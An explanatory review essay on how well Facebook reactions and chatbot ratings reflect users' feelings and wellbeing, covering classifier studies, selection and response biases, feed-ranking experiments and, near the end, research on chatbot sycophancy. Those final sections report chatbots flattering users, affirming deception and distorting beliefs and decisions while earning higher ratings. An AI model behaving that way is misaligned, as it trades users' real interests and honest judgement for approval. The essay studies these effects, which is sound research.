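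*Facebook reactions in the context of politics and social issues* (2024), a review of 64 articles by Anwar and Giglietto, includes some evidence on the other side. One of those articles found that reactions were too unstable to show any clear pattern of people protecting their own or each other's public image. Another found that people perceive most of the newer reactions as more deliberate than a Like. That could make them better or worse reports of feeling, because a person who pauses before choosing may be working out what they feel or how the choice will look.

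Users have less reason to stage a feeling when they react to a chatbot's reply in a private chat, because no friends are watching.

### What people use each button for

*An exploratory study of social media users' engagement with COVID-19 vaccine-related content* (Al-Zaman, Benis and Rathinaswamy, 2021) lists the meanings that earlier research gave each button. The table combines this list with uses that Wisniewski and colleagues describe, and with two from *Jointly Learning to Detect Emotions and Predict Facebook Reactions* by Graziani, Melacci and Gori (2019), who read through many posts and their reactions.

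| Button | Obvious meaning | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Affection | Support for someone in trouble; possibly pleasure at their misfortune |
| Haha | Amusement | Mockery; rejection of what the post claims |
| Wow | Surprise | Scepticism, muted disdain, fear |
| Sad | Sadness | Sympathy and support |
| Angry | Anger | Disgust, denial, dislike; support for someone who has been wronged |

Readers have no buttons for fear and disgust, so they express these feelings with Wow and Angry. Graziani and colleagues give the example of a news story about a large snake that fell from an overhead compartment during a flight. Readers mostly reacted with Wow, but the story is frightening as well as surprising.

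Haha is the hardest reaction to interpret. Al-Zaman and colleagues studied the 10,000 most popular Facebook posts in Bangla about COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. These received about 528,000 Hahas, twice as many as Wow, Sad and Angry combined. Leaving out Like and Wow, we can count Love and Care (a button Facebook added in 2020) as positive and Sad and Angry as negative. Then 87% of the reactions are positive if the Hahas express joy, but only 53% if they express mockery. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the counts. Al-Zaman and colleagues class Haha as negative in one sentence and positive in another, and they note that some earlier researchers left it out because it was so ambiguous.

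The meaning of Wow seems to depend on who is using it. Anwar and Giglietto describe a study of news about Mexico's 2018 elections in which Wow was associated with negative stories and seemed to express disbelief rather than amazement. On the Syrian page, Wow correlated with Haha (0.47) and Love (0.42) but barely with Angry (0.10). A system that learned to interpret Wow from either set of posts would probably misinterpret it in the other.

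Love, Sad and Angry are more consistent. Anwar and Giglietto conclude that Love is always positive, and Sad and Angry always negative. But when people put a Sad on a friend's post about a bereavement, they're usually sorry about the death and may be glad that the friend shared the news. Some photos on the Syrian page received nearly equal numbers of Loves and Sads. Many of these showed children at festivals or at play during the war, and Geboers and colleagues interpreted the mixture as a sign of hope and solidarity. A system that treated each Sad as a complaint would learn to show people fewer such posts.

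### What classifiers trained on reactions show

Despite this ambiguity, reactions carry information about emotion. Some of the best evidence comes from software that learned to recognise emotion in text with reactions as its only labels. Pool and Nissim (2016), in *Distant supervision for emotion detection using Facebook reactions*, built an early example only months after the launch. They downloaded up to 1,000 recent posts from each of 14 public pages, including those of CNN, Disney and a cooking magazine. They labelled each post with its most common reaction, ignoring Likes, and counted Love and Haha as joy and Wow as surprise. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from a post's words, using the pages that gave the best results in early tests.

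They tested it on three collections that other researchers had already labelled: news headlines, sentences from fairy tales, and descriptions of emotional events. Its average F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.41 on the headlines, 0.46 on the fairy tales and 0.41 on the events. Those scores are modest by later standards but were competitive in 2016. The rival systems mostly relied on hand-compiled emotion dictionaries, while this one needed neither a dictionary nor paid annotators. It scored 0.41 on anger in headlines, against 0.28 for the best of the earlier systems.

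The averages combine very different scores for different emotions. The classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on joy in all three collections, but below 0.1 on surprise in both collections that included it. It scored only 0.07 on anger in fairy tales, where an earlier system had reached 0.65. It couldn't recognise fear, because no button had supplied examples of it.

Graziani and colleagues later trained a neural network on about 95,000 newspaper posts with reactions and on text labeled with emotions. They describe the relationship between reactions and emotions as "weak and distant". They gave the network flexible rules that could link a button to more than one emotion. For example, a post with mostly Wows expresses surprise or fear, and one with mostly Angrys expresses anger or disgust. These rules improved the network's predictions of every reaction, while fixed one-to-one matches helped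 far less. This fits the evidence that people use the same button for different emotions.

These results don't show whether readers felt the emotions they reported. In the headlines and the fairy tales, annotators decided which emotion each sentence expressed. A classifier that matches their labels has learned that certain words, such as those in a report of a shooting, make readers press Sad and annotators write "sadness". Both groups may be following the same convention about which response suits the topic. A reader who pressed Sad and felt nothing would have been as useful for training the classifier as one who cried.

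The third collection is a tougher test because its labels come from the people who felt the emotions. Researchers asked about 3,000 students around the world to describe times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Pool and Nissim's classifier did reasonably well on joy (0.53) and sadness (0.44), so the events that draw Love, Haha or Sad reactions resemble events that people remember as joyful or sad. I wouldn't expect that if people pressed the buttons at random or only out of habit. But the students were recalling their own lives, and had been asked for an example of each emotion, so their answers can't show whether a stranger who reads about such an event and presses Sad feels sad.

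Labels based on the most common reaction also hide how much readers disagree. One post in Pool and Nissim's data announced that Walt Disney World would put up fences and warning signs along its waterways. Of its 5,073 reactions, 4,483 were Likes. The post counted as "sad" because of 284 Sads, about 6% of the total, although another 170 people pressed Angry. Pool and Nissim also mention a post about Chile beating Colombia at football, where the reactions depended on which team people supported. A crowd's most common reaction may be a fair guide to a post's topic, but a system that adapts to one user has to interpret that user's own reaction.

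### Comparing expression with felt emotion

To find out whether a public expression matches a feeling, researchers need to ask people privately how they feel. The usual method is experience sampling, in which people answer short questions about their current feelings several times a day. Two projects have compared these answers with what the same people wrote on social media.

In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) counted the emotion words in Facebook posts by young adults from four experience-sampling studies. Such counts are a common way to measure mood online, but they did not predict how the participants said they felt, or vice versa.

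When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger samples, the link between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of the six models it was in the wrong direction. More positive words could go with feeling worse, for example. A platform with millions of users could easily find such a link and trust it because it was significant.

When human judges read the posts themselves and rated how emotional they were, the ratings did consistently predict how the authors felt. Agreement between authors and outside readers was poor in the labelling studies, but those readers had to name specific emotions, which is probably harder than judging the general tone of a post.

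Panger had people rate the emotions in their own posts, which avoids misreading by outsiders. His 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users reported their feelings for a week and rated their recent posts. On a scale from very negative to very positive, the correlation between a person's average post and average feeling was 0.44 on Facebook and 0.47 on Twitter, so posts accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in how people felt. The correlation was stronger for people who posted more often, as one would expect if averages based on a few posts are unreliable.

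It also varied by emotion. These are the correlations for some of the 36 emotions that Panger measured, after he adjusted for people's different habits in using rating scales:

| Emotion | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Amused | 0.15 | not among the five lowest or highest |
| Surprised | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Angry | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Loving | 0.54 | not among the five lowest or highest |
| Lonely | 0.62 | 0.62 |

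On Facebook, the emotions in people's posts matched what they felt least well for amusement, surprise and anger, the emotions closest to Haha, Wow and Angry. The match was much closer for love. People weren't necessarily faking amusement, because Panger compared averages over a period, and someone may have been truly amused when they posted a joke during a miserable week. But for a system that aims at wellbeing, how someone felt over the week matters more than how they felt when they posted.

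Panger also tested whether some people's posts were a better guide to their negative feelings than others'. On Facebook, posts were a weaker guide for people who paid close attention to what others expected of them or who worried about what they posted. Such concerns had little consistent effect on Twitter, where posts were a better guide for people who were more depressed, neurotic or introverted. He tested many traits, and only 9 of his 23 predictions held on Facebook and 4 on Twitter, so the result for any single trait is uncertain. Still, the difference between the platforms suggests that the same person may express feelings more or less honestly depending on who is likely to see the post.

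Both projects studied posts that people wrote. Reactions could be more accurate or less accurate than posts as reports of feeling. A reaction takes one tap, so people have less time to polish their image. But they also have only a handful of options and are responding to someone else's news, so sympathy and good manners probably play a larger part. None of the studies cited here tests this directly by comparing button presses with what people felt as they pressed.

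Researchers could run a simple test by asking volunteers how they feel just after they react to a post, and hiding the reactions of a randomly chosen half of the volunteers from everyone else. If hidden reactions matched feelings better than visible ones, the audience would be part of the reason that reactions and feelings differ. Researchers would also need to ask volunteers how they feel after reading a post and scrolling on without reacting, because someone can feel sad and press nothing.

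## Whose reactions are recorded, and what biases them?

Nearly everyone who reads a post or a chatbot's reply leaves no reaction. On Meta's chatbots, users gave a Love reaction to about 0.1% of replies. Reaction counts therefore reflect a small minority, who may not feel the way other readers do. Their reactions may also differ from what they feel. Collecting more data doesn't reduce either problem.

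### Silence isn't neutral

In the training data of Han and colleagues, a reply without a heart is marked 0 whether the user hated it, loved it without bothering to tap, or never finished reading it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with a different signal, copying text from a chatbot's answer. According to the paper, a satisfied user may copy nothing, and people who ask factual questions often copy good answers, while people in open-ended chats rarely do, however satisfied they are. If people's use of hearts also depends on the kind of conversation, a reward model may learn which kinds attract hearts rather than which replies please people.

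Which reactions go unrecorded depends on the service. Vernade and Cappé (2015), in *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, found that people are more likely to rate a film if they would rate it highly. People tend to rate songs they like or dislike and skip those they feel indifferent about, according to *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019). Thumbs ratings on chatbots skew negative. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, say that users respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. They cite one service where the share of good answers was 34% according to the raw ratings and 83% according to a corrected estimate.

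Negative feedback is much less common than positive feedback on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2022 in which negative reactions were used about 0.5% as often as positive ones. They mention it while discussing controls such as the X that hides a post, so the figure may not refer mainly to Sad and Angry. Users may dislike a much larger share of posts than this figure suggests, because they may be less likely to react to posts they dislike. For example, if people enjoyed 80% of the posts they saw and disliked 20%, but were 50 times as likely to react to a post they enjoyed, negative reactions would still be 0.5% as common as positive ones.

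### How the worse post can win

Suppose two posts each reach a million readers. One is a rousing story that helps 60% and harms 40%. The other is a dry but useful guide that helps 80% and harms 20%. Readers who enjoyed the story often say so, but few people think to put a heart on a guide.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers helped | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Share of helped readers who react | 1% | 0.2% |
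| Positive reactions | 6,000 | 1,600 |
| Readers harmed | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of harmed readers who react | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Negative reactions | 400 | 200 |
| Positive share of all reactions | 94% | 89% |

A system that ranks by either the share or the number of positive reactions puts A first. All the reactions are sincere, and the ranking is wrong only because of who reacted.

Inverse-propensity weighting is the standard correction. It weights each response by one over the probability of recording it, so that a response from a group that seldom responds counts for more:

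estimated number of readers = sum of (1 / probability of recording each response)

On Post A, each positive reaction stands for 100 readers and each negative one for 1,000, which recovers the totals of 600,000 helped and 400,000 harmed. On Post B, the weights are 500 and 1,000, which give 800,000 helped and 200,000 harmed, so B now ranks above A. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Recommendations as Treatments* that estimates weighted this way are right on average if the probabilities of reacting are right.

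The platform doesn't know these probabilities. It can see that 6,400 of Post A's million readers reacted, a rate of 0.64%, but correcting for that single rate gives every reaction the same weight and leaves the positive share at 94%. It can also estimate separate rates by country, age group or topic, which it records. But in this example, whether readers respond depends on whether they felt helped or harmed, and the platform has no record of that for those who stay silent.

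The platform can't work out from the reactions what share of readers a post helped. Post A's 6,000 positive and 400 negative reactions could have come from a post that helped 94% of its readers, if helped and harmed readers both reacted at 0.64%, or from one that helped only 20%, if helped readers reacted at 3% and harmed readers at 0.05%. Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as two equations with three unknowns. The platform knows the two reaction counts, but not the share of readers helped or the response rate of each group.

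To measure how missing ratings bias estimates of satisfaction, researchers simulated users who rated only some of 10,232 chatbot answers on 18 topics. GPT-4 had already scored all the answers, and about 62% counted as satisfactory. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by each topic's response rate gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw average was 26% and the weighted estimate only 38%.

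The estimate became 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, when the researchers added the assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. This result is less impressive because the assumed 7% matched the average response rate of satisfied users in the simulation. When the researchers made dissatisfied users no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the same assumptions produced an error of 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average. On a platform where unhappy users mostly keep quiet, these assumptions would push the correction in the wrong direction.

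A platform can instead ask a random sample of readers, including those who didn't react. If 60% of the sample say that Post A helped them, the 6,000 positive reactions per million readers mean that 1% of the readers it helped reacted positively. Schnabel and colleagues tested this approach on Yahoo's song ratings. Users had given over 300,000 ratings to songs they picked themselves, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how likely users were to rate a song, depending on the score they would give it. Correcting for these probabilities cut the mean squared error of their predictions on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

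Probabilities from one kind of item may be wrong for another, though. Applying Post A's weights to Post B would give an estimate that B helped 44% of its readers, when it helped 80%. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) gives a general proof that the weighted estimate stays biased if some unrecorded factor affects both whether people respond and how they rate. Using a few random ratings only to choose the correction doesn't remove that bias.

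### Habits of answering

Even if everyone answered, people with the same feelings would give different answers. Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. A questionnaire can reveal this by including opposite statements. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to both "I felt calm today" and "I felt tense today" probably isn't reporting much about either feeling. If the researcher reverses the second answer, turning the 4 into a 2, the average is a neutral 3. A heart button has no opposite, so a user who puts hearts on everything looks the same as a very happy user.

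Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of a rating scale. Two users may be equally pleased with a reply, but one gives it 5 out of 5 and the other gives it 4. A system trained to earn 5s would learn more from the first user's tastes. Reactions have a similar bias because people differ in how strongly they must feel before they tap at all.

People also give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. This bias can create false evidence that a measure works. *An individually adjusted approach for communicating epidemiological results on health and lifestyle* notes that people typically overstate healthy behaviour. If those who overstate their exercise also overstate their health, the two answers will correlate even if exercise makes no difference to health. Users who like to appear cheerful could inflate the correlation between hearts and reported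 happiness in the same way.

Careless answers are easier to catch in a long questionnaire than in a pop-up. *Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023), a large study of mood reports, excluded anyone who gave the same rating to every item, a check that can't be applied to a single tap.

Groups of people can also use a scale differently. According to *Reporting biases in self-assessed physical and cognitive health status of older Europeans*, people with the same underlying health rate it higher or lower depending on their demographic characteristics. Language and culture can similarly change what people mean by "very happy". Some researchers check for this with vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people that every respondent rates. If respondents in one country rate the same fictional person as less healthy than respondents elsewhere do, they are probably applying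 a stricter standard, perhaps to themselves as well. A platform that compared raw mood scores between countries could mistake a difference in standards for a difference in wellbeing.

### First answers run high

People tend to report worse moods the first time someone asks. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* with law graduates who were about to take the bar exam. They randomly assigned some to keep a diary for 44 days and others to start answering the same questions on a later date. One of the later groups started a week after the exam, when anxiety should have been low. This group reported morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on how much people's answers vary) higher than the diary keepers did, and more physical symptoms, by 0.88 SD. Both groups had faced the same exam and differed only in whether they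 had answered the questions before.

Reports of vigour showed almost no such effect in this study, but in a second study, of college students, reports of evening vigour started high. Overall, Shrout and colleagues found larger effects for negative feelings and symptoms than for positive feelings. They tested whether answering changes people's feelings and whether people treat repeated questions as one conversation, and found support for neither explanation.

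The bias can make a product look helpful when it had no effect. In the student study, physical symptoms fell by 0.18 SD from the day before an exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculate that if the students had first been surveyed the day before the exam, the fall would have looked nearly three times as large. An app that asks about anxiety at sign-up and again a week later could overstate improvement in the same way.

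A diary experiment with more than 1,200 women, led by Ruben Arslan, found no sign of the effect, according to Anvari and colleagues. Arslan also worked with them on their replication, which had 5,285 online participants across three studies. In the first study, people answering for the first time scored 0.33 SD higher on anxiety than people who had answered the day before, but only 0.13 SD higher on positive feelings. In the third study, symptoms of anxiety and depression over the past two weeks were 0.12 to 0.13 SD higher.

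The second study found no difference in anxiety between the groups, but neither group had seen the anxiety questions before. This suggests that taking part in a survey hadn't simply made people calmer. If it had, the group that had already taken one should have reported less anxiety even on new questions.

Other recent results are mixed. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, which covers repeated reports of 14 emotions, found no elevation. *No initial elevation on personality self reports* found no strong effect on life satisfaction among 3,329 people online. The randomised evidence for negative moods gives developers good reason to expect some bias in first answers, but its size varies too much between studies to subtract a standard amount. Questions about life satisfaction seem less prone to this bias.

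### The question and the button

Question wording can affect the answers even when the same people are asked about the same post, as in the gap Cunningham and colleagues reported between asking about a user's own anger and asking about other people's. Survey researchers ask about other people because respondents may be more candid about others than about themselves. But someone can be sure that a post will anger people without feeling angry, so a system that needs first-party labels can't treat the two answers as interchangeable.

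Several participants said it was hard to get anything but 4s and 5s on a five-point scale. One reason is that a mildly amusing post and a life-changing one can both be "worth your time". YouTube has used a lopsided scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the favourable answers but groups all the unfavourable ones together, and a system that aims at wellbeing would need to tell a dull video from a distressing one.

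Companies can also choose a question's wording to suit a decision they already want to make. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Such a question may help reduce misinformation, but the answers are not an independent report of users' feelings.

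A button's label affects which comments people click on, much as a question's wording affects the answers. In an experiment with more than 700 readers of online news (UT News, *Respect button is better for democracy than like button study finds*, 2013), everyone saw the same comment sections, but a third had a Like button, a third Recommend and a third Respect. *Like, Recommend, or Respect?* (Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco) reports that in some instances people with the Respect button clicked more on comments they disagreed with and less on comments from their own side. People can respect an argument they dislike, but a Like button doesn't let them record that. The label's effect was inconsistent, and Recommend gave different results on the two issues in the study, but the effect was enough to change which comments looked popular.

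### Reactions to other people's reactions

On the Syrian opposition page, Geboers and colleagues couldn't tell whether users had copied each other's reactions or simply felt the same way. An experiment can separate the two by faking the earlier reactions. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added a single upvote or downvote to randomly chosen comments on a news site. An extra upvote raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32%. Aral adds in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the effect lasted over five months and raised the comments' final ratings by 25%. Users corrected the fake downvotes, so these had no lasting effect.

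Because fake upvotes had a lasting effect and fake downvotes didn't, the errors can't cancel out over many comments, and ratings end up too high on average. Later votes also aren't independent judgments of a comment's quality. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the herding appeared in stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not in every topic.

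The votes were ratings of how much people enjoyed a comment, so the experiment doesn't show that people also copy Sad or Angry reactions. Nor does it show whether the extra upvote changed how people voted or how much they enjoyed the comment. Some readers may have enjoyed a comment more because someone else had upvoted it. Either way, the result for a ranking system is much the same, since an early heart can lead to more hearts that have nothing to do with the post's content.

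### What a randomised comparison removes

A company that randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot and asks both groups how they feel can compare the versions without perfectly accurate answers. If everyone overstates their happiness by half a point, both averages are too high, but the difference between them is right. Random assignment also spreads habitual agreers, careless answerers and people from different cultures evenly across the two groups. Initial elevation cancels on average if both groups have answered equally often, but not if the company has already surveyed only one of them.

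A bias that affects both groups equally can still shrink the measured difference between them. If 20% of each group answer at random, the measured difference will be only 80% of the true one. If most people already choose the top of the scale, a better version has little room to score higher.

Randomly assigning users to two versions doesn't remove selection bias from the comparison if the version affects who responds. A company could randomly assign a million readers to Post A and another million to Post B and still get the misleading counts in the example above. Likewise, a chatbot that ends each reply with a warm sign-off might raise the share of pleased users who tap a heart from 1% to 1.5%, which would increase hearts by half without making anyone more pleased.

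Dropouts cause a similar problem when unhappy users leave before the survey. In the first study by Anvari and colleagues, 21.4% of the group who took two surveys dropped out, against 17.5% of the group who took one. To check whether dropout explained the elevation in scores, the researchers gave 46 of the missing people the highest possible anxiety score, and the elevation remained.

Visible reactions also undermine the comparison, because users of both versions may see the same posts. A heart from someone in one group can prompt a heart from someone in the other, so the groups don't respond independently.

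A version of a system can also change the standard people use to judge their own lives. *FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective and May Impede Natural Recovery*, a highly critical review of an online therapy, calls this response-shift bias when a treatment causes it. Someone who talks every day to a chatbot that often praises them might come to expect more warmth from people, and so give the same support from friends a lower score. Comparing randomly assigned groups would show that the scores differ, but not whether the support or the standard had changed. The company could look for a shift by asking both groups to rate the same fictional person's friendships.

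## Do positive reactions track wellbeing?

A reaction can accurately report a feeling and still be a poor guide to how someone's life is going. A person who reads that a friend's mother has died will probably feel sad, but wouldn't be better off if the feed had hidden the post. Someone who reads about an injustice may value the anger it causes. And a comforting reply from a chatbot can leave a user worse off, for example when it delays an honest look at a romantic relationship.

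### Wanted feelings and lasting ones

People sometimes want to feel unpleasant emotions. In *The Secret to Happiness* (2017), Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues asked 2,324 people in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Happier people more often felt the emotions they wanted, including unpleasant ones such as hatred. The pattern held even for people who wanted more unpleasant emotion than they typically felt. This is a correlation, and contented people may come to want what they already feel. But the finding makes an angry reaction harder to interpret, even when the reader really is angry. Two readers may be equally angry about a post while one is glad to have seen it and the other wishes they hadn't, so a platform would have to ask them how they feel about having seen it.

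Even a wanted emotion can do harm. Someone may want to stay angry with a former partner for years.

How much a reply improves a user's day also depends on how long the effect lasts. Suppose a warm reply raises a user's mood by one point on the OECD's diary scale (−3 to +3) for ten minutes. Over a waking day of 960 minutes, the user's average mood rises by 10/960, or about 0.01 points. The user's heart reaction may be sincere even though the reply hardly changed how the day felt. To make a larger difference, for better or worse, the reply has to affect what the user does next, perhaps by prompting them to call a friend or by replacing a call they would have made. Life satisfaction is even further removed from the reaction, because it depends on much that never comes up in the chat.

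### What Twitter's ranking made people feel

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. They rated how happy, angry, sad and anxious each tweet made them, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

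Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked tweets raised readers' anger by 0.27 SD, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention, and pleasant feelings should bring people back. This prediction was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support.

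This ranking made readers happier, but it raised their anger by more than twice as much. If Twitter had measured only happiness, the ranking would have looked like an improvement.

Readers wanted the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD more than the chronological ones. The political tweets that the ranking picked made readers 0.37 SD angrier, and readers wanted them 0.18 SD less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. Mark Zuckerberg described a similar mismatch on Facebook in a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

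Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious. So the tweets people didn't want were generally the ones that upset them, and most of the extra anger in Twitter's ranking was probably not the kind people value.

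The simulated feed was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much as before towards the other. Readers seem to have been willing to keep hostility they agreed with. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side, which suggests the problem can be fixed. There may also have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, because the simulation used only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking.

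The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring. The study measured how participants felt about single tweets at one point in time, not how their lives were going.

### Why feeds barely move wellbeing scores

Platforms have asked users about wellbeing directly. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, but held back the change from one group for six months. It then surveyed 100,000 people across both groups, and Cunningham and colleagues report that general wellbeing did not differ. In another test of the same change, the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, so a product can please its users a little more without any visible gain in their wellbeing. Instagram tried hiding like counts on posts. Reports of negative social comparison,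 in which people feel worse after comparing themselves with others, fell by 2%, but general wellbeing again did not change.

These results are typical, since even large ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. The 0.05 SD is relative to how much people differ in wellbeing, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 SD rise in anger on Twitter, which is relative to how much feelings vary from tweet to tweet.

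Small effects are hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for a randomised experiment with two equal groups is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / (effect in SD)²

An experiment needs about 6,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.05 SD, and 40,000 per group for an effect of 0.02 SD. Most academic experiments are far too small for that, so a null result often means only that the effect wasn't large.

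Facebook's survey is harder to dismiss because it could have detected an average difference of roughly 0.02 SD if the two groups were about equal in size. But harm to a few people may barely change the average. Suppose a new ranking lowers wellbeing by 0.2 SD for 5% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take about 160,000 people per group. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

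An experiment like Facebook's also misses effects that reach both groups. Publishers write for the ranking that most people have, and users held back from the new ranking read many of the same posts. If the new ranking had made everyone's posts angrier, both groups would have suffered and the difference between them would have been small.

An experiment's result can even reverse depending on when it is measured. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experiment measured activity rather than wellbeing, but there is no reason to think that wellbeing responds faster.

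*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments with a bigger intervention, taking the platform away. Some users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, while the comparison group did so for only the first of those weeks. Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. Participants knew whether they had left, so some of the gain may reflect what they expected to feel. The last weeks of an election campaign may also be an unusually bad time to be on Facebook.

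If leaving Facebook altogether changes people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD, it's no surprise that reordering posts rarely has a measurable effect. Ranking could still matter, because someone who leaves loses the good parts of the platform along with the bad, and the effects partly cancel out. A ranking that removed only the bad parts could in principle help more than leaving does. But nobody could find such a ranking by looking for small changes in wellbeing scores, whereas reactions respond to a ranking change within hours.

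### Approval of answers that may do harm

Chatbots might be different. A user can spend an hour with one discussing a divorce, and a bad answer can lead directly to a bad decision. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them worked. They were interested in three ways in which a chatbot could lead people away from their own judgement:

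- It could distort their beliefs, for example by confirming that they are under surveillance.
- It could distort their value judgements, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" when asked who is in the right.
- It could distort their actions, for example by writing a break-up message that they send word for word.

A language model rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, or about one in 1,300.

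To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers used over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and was consistent across topics.

They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't really their own. Regret probably explains the difference. A user who sends a message that the chatbot wrote, then comes back and types "it wasn't me", knows something went wrong. Most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them still believed in it, so they had no reason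 to complain.

Thumbs ratings therefore carry some information about harm if the user notices it and returns to the same conversation. They don't capture harm that comes later or that the user can't see.

The evidence has gaps. The users who rate are self-selected. Sharma and colleagues treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, even though a user may have liked only one useful paragraph. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel may be more generous raters than people who ask it to fix their code, although the consistency across topics makes that less likely. A conversation with potential for harm also may not lead to any. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message may send it and be glad.

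Training on such ratings could in theory teach a chatbot to distort. Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of this with one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets. If the model favoured distorting answers, the selected answers should have been distorting more often as the sets grew.

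They didn't become much more or less common. The preference model didn't reproduce the preference in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The language model that judged the answers was inconsistent, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Flattery under random assignment

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, because the researchers decide which answer each person gets. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users. They first showed that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

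They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict or to repair it. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. One possible mechanism, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, is that the flattering answers mentioned the other person or their point of view less often.

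Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad for someone, since some people are in the right. But a chatbot that agrees with everybody also agrees with people who are in the wrong, and its users still prefer it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The neutral version gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

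After each session, people who used the sycophantic version said they felt better and more understood, and that the conversation had been more helpful. It scored best of the three versions on every immediate measure a company might collect. Over the three weeks, though, its users were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD). They spent just as much time with other people, and general mood didn't differ between the versions.

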